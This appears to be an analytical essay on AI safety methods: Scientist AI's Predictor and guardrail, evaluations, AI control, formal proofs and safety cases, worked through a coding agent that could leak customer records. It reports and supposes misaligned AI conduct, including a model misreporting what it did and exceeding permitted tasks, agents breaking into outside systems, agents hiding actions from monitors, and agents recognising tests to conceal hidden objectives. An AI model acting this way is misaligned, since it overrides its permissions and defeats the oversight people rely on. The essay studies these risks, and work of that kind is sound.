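Bengio and colleagues also state the condition formally. Roughly, if two possible futures are equally likely under the prior and fit the same past, swapping them must make no difference. In one example, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and publishing a forecast of an upward step makes that step more likely. A predictor that meets the condition can't steer the number towards +10 from both sides of zero, because any pull towards +10 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −10 on the other. But it could steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror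 image.

The training process has to meet this condition, although a half-trained Predictor may still make lopsided errors. The condition is hard to check from outside, so a customer would depend on the developer's records or on an auditor who had inspected the training.

### Withholding risky answers

Before the system releases an answer, the program around the Predictor, called the *scaffold*, gets two more estimates from it: the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer, and the probability of the same harm if the system releases nothing. If the difference is too large, the guardrail withholds the answer.

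In LawZero's example, a user enters the statement that a certain procedure will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent. It also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

The rule compares log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 per cent, an increase to 30 per cent would raise the log-odds by about 3.7, which multiplies the odds by about 42. For small risks, the rule depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so an increase from one in a billion to one in 100 million counts about as much as an increase from one in 1,000 to one in 100, unless the developer sets a floor for tiny probabilities.

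Scientist AI combines safety by design with a guardrail, which is the kind of protection that control uses. The design also treats withholding an answer as safe, which may not be true when someone asks about an emergency.

The coding company would mainly want the Predictor to check its agent's actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the benefits, harms and uncertainty before the patch is installed. Other controls and independent checks stay in place in case the Predictor is wrong.

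A prediction can also fail to improve an agent's behaviour. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compared agents that received no predictions, agents that could ignore them, and agents whose actions a guardrail could block. The experiments did not use Scientist AI, but they are a reason to test the whole system, not only the Predictor's accuracy.

### The theorem

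Training adjusts a network's initially random numbers in small steps, and even if the target is harmless, it might stop at a Predictor that systematically underestimates some harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if, even with its guardrail in place, it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers.

They sort all possible Predictors into bands with a similar loss, and define two quantities:

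- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band under the random starting distribution.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share within any band, at any stage.

The theorem is that, at every stage of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. Before training, the dangerous share of any band is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that share by at most C_bad, so it is never more than C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, weighted by how likely training is to be in each:

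P(dangerous) = Σ P(dangerous | band) × P(band) ≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ P(band) = C_bad × R_shell.

The last step holds because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. Suppose three bands start with 1, 2 and 4 dangerous Predictors in a million, and training multiplies each share by at most 5. The chance of a dangerous Predictor is then at most 4 × 5 = 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000, whichever band training reaches.

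The same proof would work for a training method that rewarded consequences. If a method always produced a dangerous Predictor, C_bad would be at least 1/R_shell, so the bound would be 1 or more and therefore uninformative. The case for safety depends on C_bad and R_shell both being small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice, so the theorem, unlike the certificates used in guaranteed safe AI, doesn't give a reviewer a number to check.

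They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compared this to the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, a random player has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of finding them all.

Computers do win at Go, however, because their training rewards winning. The rarity of an outcome is no protection when training favours it. Bengio answers that nothing in the Predictor's training would favour harm, which is also the reason to expect a small C_bad. But training could still favour harm by accident. Suppose that, among equally accurate networks, training happened to favour those that plan ahead internally, and that such networks were more likely to deceive people. C_bad could then be very large even though nobody had rewarded deception.

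### Ten thousand errors and one shared cause

The paper uses a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate how small R_shell might be. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 important replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

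Now suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single fault causes all the errors. For example, the Predictor might have learned to read a certain style of manipulation as friendly encouragement. The probability of all 10,000 errors is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰,

which is 1 in 1,000 for every practical purpose. Even a one-in-a-billion shared cause would be 10¹⁹'⁹⁹¹ times more likely than the independent errors. Requiring a million errors instead of 10,000 wouldn't help either, because the same fault could cause them all.

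Bengio and colleagues say that the 1 per cent figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the true share of dangerous Predictors, including those with a shared fault. So the example doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows that 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ can't be used to estimate R_shell. Shared faults are a serious possibility because neural networks use the same learned features to answer many questions.

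The paper replies that a broad fault would increase the loss and move the Predictor into a different band. This reply is weaker for a fault confined to one subject. Suppose questions about safety carry 10 per cent of the weight in training, and a fault affects one in 1,000 of them. The fault then affects only 0.01 per cent of the total weight, so it may barely change the loss.

An appendix gives a geometric argument for rarity, which has a similar weakness. A Predictor's errors can be represented as an arrow in a space with, say, 10,000 directions, of which 100 matter for some harm. If the arrow points at random, those 100 directions account for 1 per cent of its squared length on average, and the chance that they account for 5 per cent or more is below 10⁻⁸⁹. But if training leaves errors in only 200 directions, including those 100, the average share is 50 per cent, and a share of at least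 5 per cent is almost certain. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can break down if the harmful errors lie in directions that have little effect on the loss.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem concerns one danger, a Predictor that turns out to have aims of its own. Bengio and colleagues state clearly what it doesn't cover.

| Danger | Example | Why the theorem doesn't cover it |
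|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A criminal uses accurate answers to plan an attack | The Predictor works as intended |
| Honest mistakes | The guardrail fails to recognise one unusual leak | The error is isolated and serves no aim |
| Agents built on the Predictor | A program uses its forecasts to pursue a sales target | The goal comes from the surrounding program |
| Gaps in the data | No record describes a new method of attack | The theorem judges harm by the posterior, which has the same gap |
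| Answers that are harmful together | Many users each get one harmless piece of a dangerous plan | A limit on each answer doesn't automatically limit the total |

Small increases in risk can accumulate quickly over many answers. If each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects add up, 500 answers raise them by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. The developer would need to limit the total increase as well as the increase from each answer.

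To reduce misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access to the full system. They are optimistic that a public version would need only two rules: users may ask only for facts, and they may not ask what an agent would do. Without the second rule, someone could ask what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug.

Honest mistakes by the guardrail matter most to the coding company, because a single missed leak would be a serious unauthorised action. If both factors were small, the theorem would support the claim that the guardrail isn't letting harmful actions through for reasons of its own. But the theorem doesn't show what share of leaks the guardrail would catch, so the company would still have to test the guardrail with red-team attacks.

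### How to prove the theory wrong

Bengio and colleagues propose tests that could refute their assumptions. To test whether dangerous Predictors are rare, researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss, and have a red team search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many within a narrow band of loss would refute the claim that R_shell is small.

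Finding no dangerous Predictor would be much weaker evidence. If 3,000 independently trained Predictors included no dangerous one, the 3/n rule would support an upper bound of only 1 in 1,000 on the chance that a Predictor trained the same way is dangerous. Few developers could afford to train 3,000 large models, and the red team would also have to be able to recognise a dangerous Predictor. Small models would be cheaper to study, but the result might not apply to large ones.

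C_bad could also turn out to be large. Training might favour dangerous Predictors by accident if anything that guides it, such as the size and direction of the adjustments, predicts which of several equally accurate Predictors are dangerous. Researchers could check for this.

Other tests check whether the Predictor gives consistent answers when researchers rephrase or translate a question, and whether it treats "X is true" differently from "someone said X". Developers could start by running these tests on small systems, and failures would be informative even if successes weren't conclusive.

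### Does the Predictor report what it knows?

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to get a model to report what it has worked out internally. Suppose the coding agent copies customer records and then edits the log. A guardrail might work out that the log is false but still answer that no leak occurred, because that is what a person reading the log would say. If nobody discovers such leaks, the training data will contain no examples that correct the guardrail's answer.

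LawZero's reply begins by separating facts from claims, which lets a user ask whether a leak occurred instead of what a reviewer would say about it. The Explainer also has to state its reasons in words, and the Predictor has to give each reason a probability. A false answer would therefore need a false explanation consistent with everything else the Predictor had learned.

Bengio doesn't claim that this fully solves the problem. He argues that the Predictor might not report something it has learned, but that people could trust its confident answers, given enough data and computing power. A guardrail could then block any action that the Predictor didn't rate as safe with high confidence. This would be safer but could block a lot of useful work.

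The argument depends on "X is true" keeping its ordinary meaning. The phrase might come to mean "a well-informed person would say X", which fits nearly all the same data. This problem would be most serious where people consistently make the same mistake, which is also where a more knowledgeable guardrail would be most useful. Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out such a change in meaning, although he had arguments against it. The 2026 paper argues that the wrong meaning would explain the whole dataset less well, but treats this as an assumption to test. It also acknowledges that a network might have beliefs that it can't put into words.

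### Can a Predictor allow for its own influence?

Some critics of Scientist AI have argued that if a predictor ignores the effects of its own answers, it will be wrong about any world that contains it. In the 2026 design, the system avoids this error by predicting what would happen if it released a given answer. The scaffold then searches for an answer that would still be accurate after its release.

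More than one forecast may be accurate when publishing a forecast affects the outcome. Suppose savers withdraw their money from a bank if a published forecast gives it at least a 50 per cent chance of failing. Suppose also that the bank fails 90 per cent of the time if they withdraw their money and 5 per cent of the time if they do not. A published forecast of either 5 or 90 per cent would then be accurate.

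There may also be no forecast that remains accurate once people act on it. Suppose a shop hires guards whenever the forecast chance of a burglary is at least 50 per cent. The actual chance is 5 per cent with guards and 60 per cent without them. Any forecast of 50 per cent or more is then too high, because the shop hires guards, and any lower forecast is too low, because it doesn't.

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the scaffold, which must follow written rules that people can audit. The rules may favour the less harmful forecast, and if no forecast is fully accurate, the scaffold can use the most accurate one. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the forecast that makes the weakest claim about the future. In the bank example, favouring the less harmful forecast would mean publishing 5 per cent, because that forecast helps to keep the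 bank open. Most people would probably want this, but it is a decision to influence events, so people should be able to see who made it and why.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also locates this problem in the scaffold. It suggests that a guardrail could use a range of probabilities and judge an action by the highest estimate of harm. The guardrail could then release the answer, withhold it or refer the decision to someone else.

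### When a scaffold turns a Predictor into an agent

A short program is enough to turn a Predictor into an agent. The program lists possible actions, uses the Predictor to find the one most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out and repeats. The better the Predictor, the better the agent will be at achieving its goal.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter accepted that a little scaffolding might turn some predictors into agents, but thought it important that developers could choose not to add it. By contrast, the commenter argued, training a system to achieve outcomes almost guarantees a powerful agent. LawZero similarly wants to put any agency into program code that people can inspect, and to use the Predictor as a guardrail.

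This helps a reviewer, who can read a goal in a program much more easily than in billions of learned numbers. But a clearly written goal can still be a bad one. An agent that searches for highly rated actions will also tend to find those that the Predictor overrates. If the guardrail misses one harmful action in 100 at random, an agent that can try 100 different harmful actions has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past it. Bengio has said that developers will also need to design agents that don't exploit such weaknesses. The coding company could reduce the risk by suspending its agent after the first blocked attempt, as it would under AI control.

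### Work up to late 2026

The July paper is purely theoretical. It leaves the safety of agents built on the Predictor to future work, although LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such agents as a current direction of research. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues said work on the system was under way and they were evaluating its components step by step.

In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page described an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during one sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to use them to tell that it is in training. The result is relevant to evaluation awareness, but it doesn't show whether a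 Predictor trained by LawZero's method would be accurate or free of hidden objectives.

### What the coding company can design

The company can redesign its agent's tasks while LawZero develops the Predictor. About 1 per cent of those tasks involve customer records, and many of these probably need only data in the right format. If the company used invented records for 90 per cent of the tasks involving customer records, only 0.1 per cent of all tasks would expose real ones.

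If proofs covered all the other tasks, 30,000 clean tests on the tasks with real records would support a bound of 1 in 10 million across all tasks, the company's limit. But tasks with real records would come up only about 1,000 times a year, so the company would need the equivalent of 30 years of realistic examples.

The bound would still depend on the agent behaving the same way in tests and in real use. But an agent with a hidden objective would have a tenth as many opportunities to copy real records. The company would have to keep the invented data free of real records, which engineers might paste in when trying to reproduce a customer's problem.

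## Choosing an approach that can be ready in time

The coding company wants its agent to start work on 1 January 2027, but LawZero is still developing its Predictor. So the company has to rely on methods it can use now or leave the agent switched off. AI developers face a similar choice with far more at stake, because they keep training new models while researchers are still working on proofs and safer designs.

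### The argument for putting tests first

Defenders of evaluation point out that the models already exist and people can test them. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside teams have tested the company's models before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, which the public could not use. This allowed METR to assess the risk of misalignment in models about which nobody could have offered a proof.

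Test results are also easy to build into policy. A rule can require a developer to test a model before release and add safeguards if it scores above a threshold. Regulators would struggle to require a proof of safety, because nobody knows how to write one. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

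When a test misses something, testers can often work out why and change the test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo still supports testing, but wants evaluators to work inside the companies and examine models during training and internal use, as well as the monitors and how staff respond to warnings.

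### Why availability may not be enough

Even if only one method is available, it may not be able to do the job. Barnett and Thiergart make this kind of argument about evaluations. They consider evaluations valuable but don't think developers should rely on them as the main way of ensuring that AI systems are safe.

Bengio's objection concerns the burden of proof. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he accepted that nobody can guarantee that current methods will fail. But he doesn't think that justifies relying on them, because he considers even a 1 per cent chance of disaster unacceptable. If he is right, and no available method can show that a system's risk is below 1 per cent, then developers shouldn't build or use that system. Bengio himself drew a milder conclusion, that researchers should try several approaches at once.

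The 1 per cent limit is just as hard for Scientist AI to meet, because LawZero's theorem doesn't give a number anyone can compute. The argument therefore supports waiting more than it supports any particular design.

Besides testing, developers can already monitor their agents, and engineers can already verify a small gateway. When the tests are too weak to support the claim, a customer can decide task by task whether to use the system. The coding company could use its agent for the 99 per cent of tasks that don't involve customer records, and have people do the other 10,000 a year until it has better evidence.

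### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

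The model improved on its predecessor in other ways, handling complex tasks better and stopping early less often, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to train an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permissions. For example, a coding agent that finds a locked folder has to recognise whether the lock is a technical fault to work around or a limit to respect.

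The decision is good evidence that tests can find real faults and that a company will sometimes act on them even when doing so hurts its business. OpenAI gave up a major launch just before its annual developer conference, on the day Anthropic released a competing model.

The Astra case doesn't show how many faults the tests missed, since testers who miss nine faults in ten will still find some. OpenAI could see from Astra's faults that the model was worse than its predecessor, but a model with a rare fault or a hidden objective might have passed.

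A second team can help estimate how much the first one missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's tests find 20 kinds of misbehaviour. An independent outside team finds 10, 5 of which OpenAI had already found. OpenAI's tests found half of what the outside team did. If they also found half of all the kinds that exist, there are about 40. The two teams have found 25, so about 15 remain. The true number will be higher if both teams tend to miss the same things, and both could miss a well-hidden objective.

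OpenAI has since arranged a search that could provide such a comparison. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed.

OpenAI also has to show that it has fixed the faults it found. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and reward the correct behaviour in training. Such training may only teach the model what testers look for. The later GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more evaluation awareness, which makes any improvement in its test scores harder to interpret.

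Deciding not to release a model also can't prevent harm during testing. According to Engadget, OpenAI's agents had by then broken into Hugging Face, Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum.

### What it takes to use each approach

Thorough testing requires computing power and skilled people with access to the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, a total of two person-years, to study one family of risks. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their safeguards, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

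Developers already use parts of AI control. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI has introduced monitoring designed to flag unusual agent behaviour within 15 minutes. That could interrupt an attack that lasts for days. But the coding company's agent does about 29 tasks every 15 minutes, and leaking customer records takes much less time than that, so the company has to block such an action before it takes effect.

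A safeguard that blocks actions will also block some harmless ones. Suppose the agent takes 50 actions per task and the monitor wrongly stops 1 per cent of them, with each error independent of the others. It would interrupt about 40 per cent of tasks, or roughly 400,000 a year. If it wrongly stopped 0.1 per cent of actions, it would still interrupt about 49,000 tasks a year. The company can reduce this number by checking only risky actions, such as connections to outside servers, but it then has to identify the risky ones correctly.

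Proof is ready for small pieces of software but not for a general assistant. ARIA dropped the deployments that would have tested gatekeepers in areas such as energy networks.

### Can Scientist AI compete and arrive in time?

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI is very close to current designs and won't take a decade to build. Developers could use the same raw data, the same kinds of neural network and much of the same training technology, but they would change how they label the data and what the training rewards. If so, LawZero could benefit from improvements that much richer companies pay for.

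LawZero is small. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that it had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hoped to have 100 within a year. It was asking the Canadian government for money, partly to pay for computing. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help it train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for other companies' models. Catherine Saine, a vice-president, told Patriquin that "maybe at the end" LawZero would also have a new model to rival ChatGPT or Claude.

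The guardrail is more likely to be ready in time, because customers could add it to agents they already use. But it may be expensive to build. If it has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, LawZero would have to keep up with the most capable models on a fraction of their developers' budgets.

A full Scientist AI also has to compete with agents. Sceptics point out that an adviser, however accurate, is at a disadvantage against a system that can act by itself. If two companies' servers fail at night, an agent can fix one company's server while the other company waits for someone to wake up and read the Predictor's advice.

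Bengio accepts that customers want agents, so he proposes building one from the Predictor. The agent would look for actions likely to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. To make the Predictor's mistakes harder to exploit, the system would also estimate how trustworthy each answer is and reject questions it can't answer reliably. According to 80,000 Hours, Bengio thinks such agents might be more capable than ordinary ones because they would reason better.

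His answer addresses the right problem, but nobody has measured how often it would leave an agent stuck. An agent that rejects every unreliable prediction will get stuck most often in unfamiliar situations, where customers may most need help. LawZero could settle much of the dispute by showing that its agent can finish long, realistic tasks about as often as a leading commercial agent.

Even a very good Predictor would not help if developers ignored it. They might ask it whether their next model is likely to escape, get a high probability, and train the model anyway because they expect a rival to do the same. Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero with Bengio, told Patriquin that the staff would open champagne if other models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. But customers might also choose other models because they are cheaper or more useful.

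### The approaches compared

| Approach | Readiness | Cost | Loss of capability | Scope | Dependence on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | In use; METR has assessed internal models from four companies | Six people for four months in Apollo Research's pilot | None from the tests, though a failure can delay a release | Faults common enough to appear in tests | High if rivals release models while one developer waits |
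| AI control | Partly in use; Asianet Newsable reports new monitoring at OpenAI | Monitoring, and staff who can act on alerts | Delays and wrongly blocked actions | Harmful actions by a model that can't beat the safeguards | Low for a customer; higher for a developer whose rivals skip the safeguards |
| Proof | Ready for small software components | Skilled labour; £59 million for ARIA's programme | Small for a firewall, probably large for a general assistant | Rules that people can state formally | Low for a firewall; high for gatekeepers, because customers can buy capable models without them |
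| Safety by design (Scientist AI) | In development; Patriquin reports that a guardrail comes first | Unknown for a full model | Unknown; 80,000 Hours reports that Bengio hopes for none | Hidden aims in the Predictor, and harms that its guardrail recognises | High if customers prefer ordinary agents |

Rivals matter much less to the coding company than to a developer. A competing software firm that uses an agent without safeguards may work faster, but its agent doesn't have the coding company's customer records. A catastrophe caused by one developer's model, however, could affect everyone. If five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6 per cent. If one developer adopts a perfectly safe method, the chance falls only to 7.8 per cent, even if the other four don't expand to take its customers.

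### A weaker promise to pause

Competition has already affected what developers are willing to promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing risks as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a February 2026 revision. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

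One reasonable argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops alone, its customers and researchers may move to less careful ones, and the dangerous models may arrive almost as soon. But if two developers are level with each other and both adopt the new rule, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, even if neither has adequate safeguards. The rule is therefore weakest when developers are closely matched. A promise to pause if the others do too would avoid this problem, provided someone could check that they had all stopped.

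People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed one of the policy's thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on 5 November that the company would report in the coming weeks on where it stood against its policy.

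### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can judge such disputes only if they see the evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators deep access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

Anthropic has come closer to this so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal systems as its risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons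 in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

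Critics soon said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

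Mowshowitz welcomes the investigations but doesn't think they fulfil the promise, which seems right. A narrow assignment can be a good way to check a specific claim, such as whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, but it is a poor way to find a problem nobody thought to include. To find such problems, evaluators need to follow up on what they hear from staff. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

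Access also doesn't guarantee that readers can check the conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. That investigation began before the new programme and is separate from it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports McCandlish's defence that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. This is a good reason to keep some details private, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement.

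Evaluators also need someone to act on what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. An evaluator with the right to publish a warning may still have no power to stop a training run.

### Slowing down so that stronger methods can mature

If the stronger methods aren't ready, developers could slow down and wait for them. In 2023 Bengio, as lead signatory of an open letter, asked companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months, but they carried on. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress so that safety measures could catch up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. OpenAI has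 also written that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

METR's investigation found that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. These figures mainly cover the months before Amodei's call, so we can't tell from them whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. Anthropic did finish training at least one more internal model in September or October.

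Suppose a better safety method will be ready in three years, and that at the old pace developers would have built a model too capable for today's safeguards in four. At 1.9 times the old pace, they would build that model in about 25 months, almost a year before the method is ready. Even at the low end of METR's interval, the model would arrive about four months before the method. If development returned to the old pace, the method would be ready a year before the model.

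AI may speed up safety research too. If it did so by the same factor of 1.9, the method would be ready in about 19 months, six months before the model. The case for slowing down is therefore strongest if AI helps safety research less than it helps capabilities. That is plausible, because developers can measure capability gains with benchmarks, while nobody can reliably measure whether a model has a hidden objective. But METR's figures don't measure the speed of safety research.

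Time helps only if people use it to develop and test the stronger methods, and it helps less if some developers continue at full speed. A government can force one company to stop without waiting for its rivals to agree. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to prevent OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Such an order would make OpenAI's pace depend less on its own promises, but it wouldn't bind Anthropic, Google or any other developer.

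## Combining the evidence in one decision

The coding company can combine several approaches. By January it could have 30,000 clean tests, a monitor that a red team has attacked, a verified gateway and a stock of invented customer records. A reviewer would then have to decide whether together these support the company's claim of at most one serious unauthorised action per 10 million tasks.

### How the approaches depend on each other

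The proof about the gateway depends on a world model, which the company has to check by testing the real network. Suppose the proof assumes that traffic can leave the company only through the gateway. An engineer can test this by trying to send a file out another way, such as through the mail server or a backup service. If any attempt succeeds, the assumption is false and the proof no longer rules out a leak.

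Control depends on tests of the safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A monitor might catch 99 per cent of the harmful actions it receives and still miss those hidden from it, so a reviewer should also ask what share of the agent's actions reaches the monitor.

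People should try to prove a design claim wrong. The coding company might claim that its invented records contain no real customers. It can search the records for every real customer's name and email address, but finding nothing means little if the search tool misses misspelled names. To check the tool, someone can hide 100 altered real records in a copy of the data and count how many the tool finds.

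### When a second kind of evidence helps

Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence for AI safety cases, including test results, formal proofs, studies of a model's internal mechanisms, expert judgement and records from real use. Engineers in aviation or nuclear power typically split the main claim into claims about components and deduce the main claim from those. Lee and colleagues think deduction alone is not enough for AI, because developers discover a model's capabilities only after training it. A case for the coding agent would therefore combine deduction about the gateway with statistics from the tests.

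Some parts of the case must all hold for the safety claim to be true. The gateway protects customer records only if the proof is valid, the list of approved servers is right and nobody has changed the software since the proof was done. If the reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each, and the doubts are unrelated, they should be about 86 per cent sure that all three hold, and each further uncertain condition lowers that figure.

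Other pieces of evidence support the same claim separately, and adding more can raise confidence. In the earlier example, an agent that recognised nine tests in ten still had a 3.9 per cent chance of having a hidden objective after 1,000 clean tests. If the internal audit, which catches 80 per cent of hidden objectives, then finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.9 per cent.

But an objective that the tests missed may be better hidden than most, so the audit may be more likely to miss it too. If the audit finds only 30 per cent of the objectives that the tests missed, the chance is still 3.1 per cent. A developer can estimate this share by having researchers implant objectives in many models, discard every model that fails the behavioural tests, and ask auditors to examine the rest.

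One finding can also depend on another. Mowshowitz quotes four claims that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI. One is that models have not attempted to subvert their safeguards during internal use, and another is that the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. If that reasoning isn't detectable, finding no attempts is much weaker evidence that there were none.

### The coding agent's numbers

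The company has three figures. In 30,000 tests, the agent never attempted a serious unauthorised action, which gives an upper bound of one attempt per 10,000 tasks. The safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts. Proofs about the gateway, the security checks and the storage system close off 90 per cent of the remaining routes to harm. If the figures are independent, the rate of serious actions is at most

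1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000,

which just meets the company's limit.

The company has to count attempts in its tests, including any that the safeguards block. If it counted only the actions that took effect, the bound of 1 in 10,000 would already include the safeguards' effect, and multiplying by 1/100 would count it twice.

The product is also less certain than its parts. The company might have 95 per cent confidence in the bound from its tests, and the same confidence in the 99 per cent figure, which comes from about 300 attacks that the safeguards stopped. Its confidence that both figures hold could then be as low as 90 per cent, and doubts about the proofs could lower it further.

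Strictly, each figure should describe only the attempts that got past the previous step:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(missed, given an attempt) × P(open route, given a missed attempt).

The company has measured averages instead. These are a fair substitute if the agent's failures are careless mistakes, unrelated to where the safeguards are weak.

If the misbehaviour is deliberate, the agent can look for weak points in the safeguards and may find better attacks than the red team did. Suppose the safeguards therefore stop only half of its attempts. The rate is then 1/10,000 × 1/2 × 1/10, or 1 in 200,000. That is five serious actions a year, fifty times the limit.

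Even that may be too optimistic. Closing 90 per cent of the routes stops 90 per cent of attempts only if the agent picks routes without regard to which are open. An agent that searches for a way out will eventually use an open one. The agent may also have behaved well in the tests because it recognised them, in which case the bound of 1 in 10,000 no longer holds.

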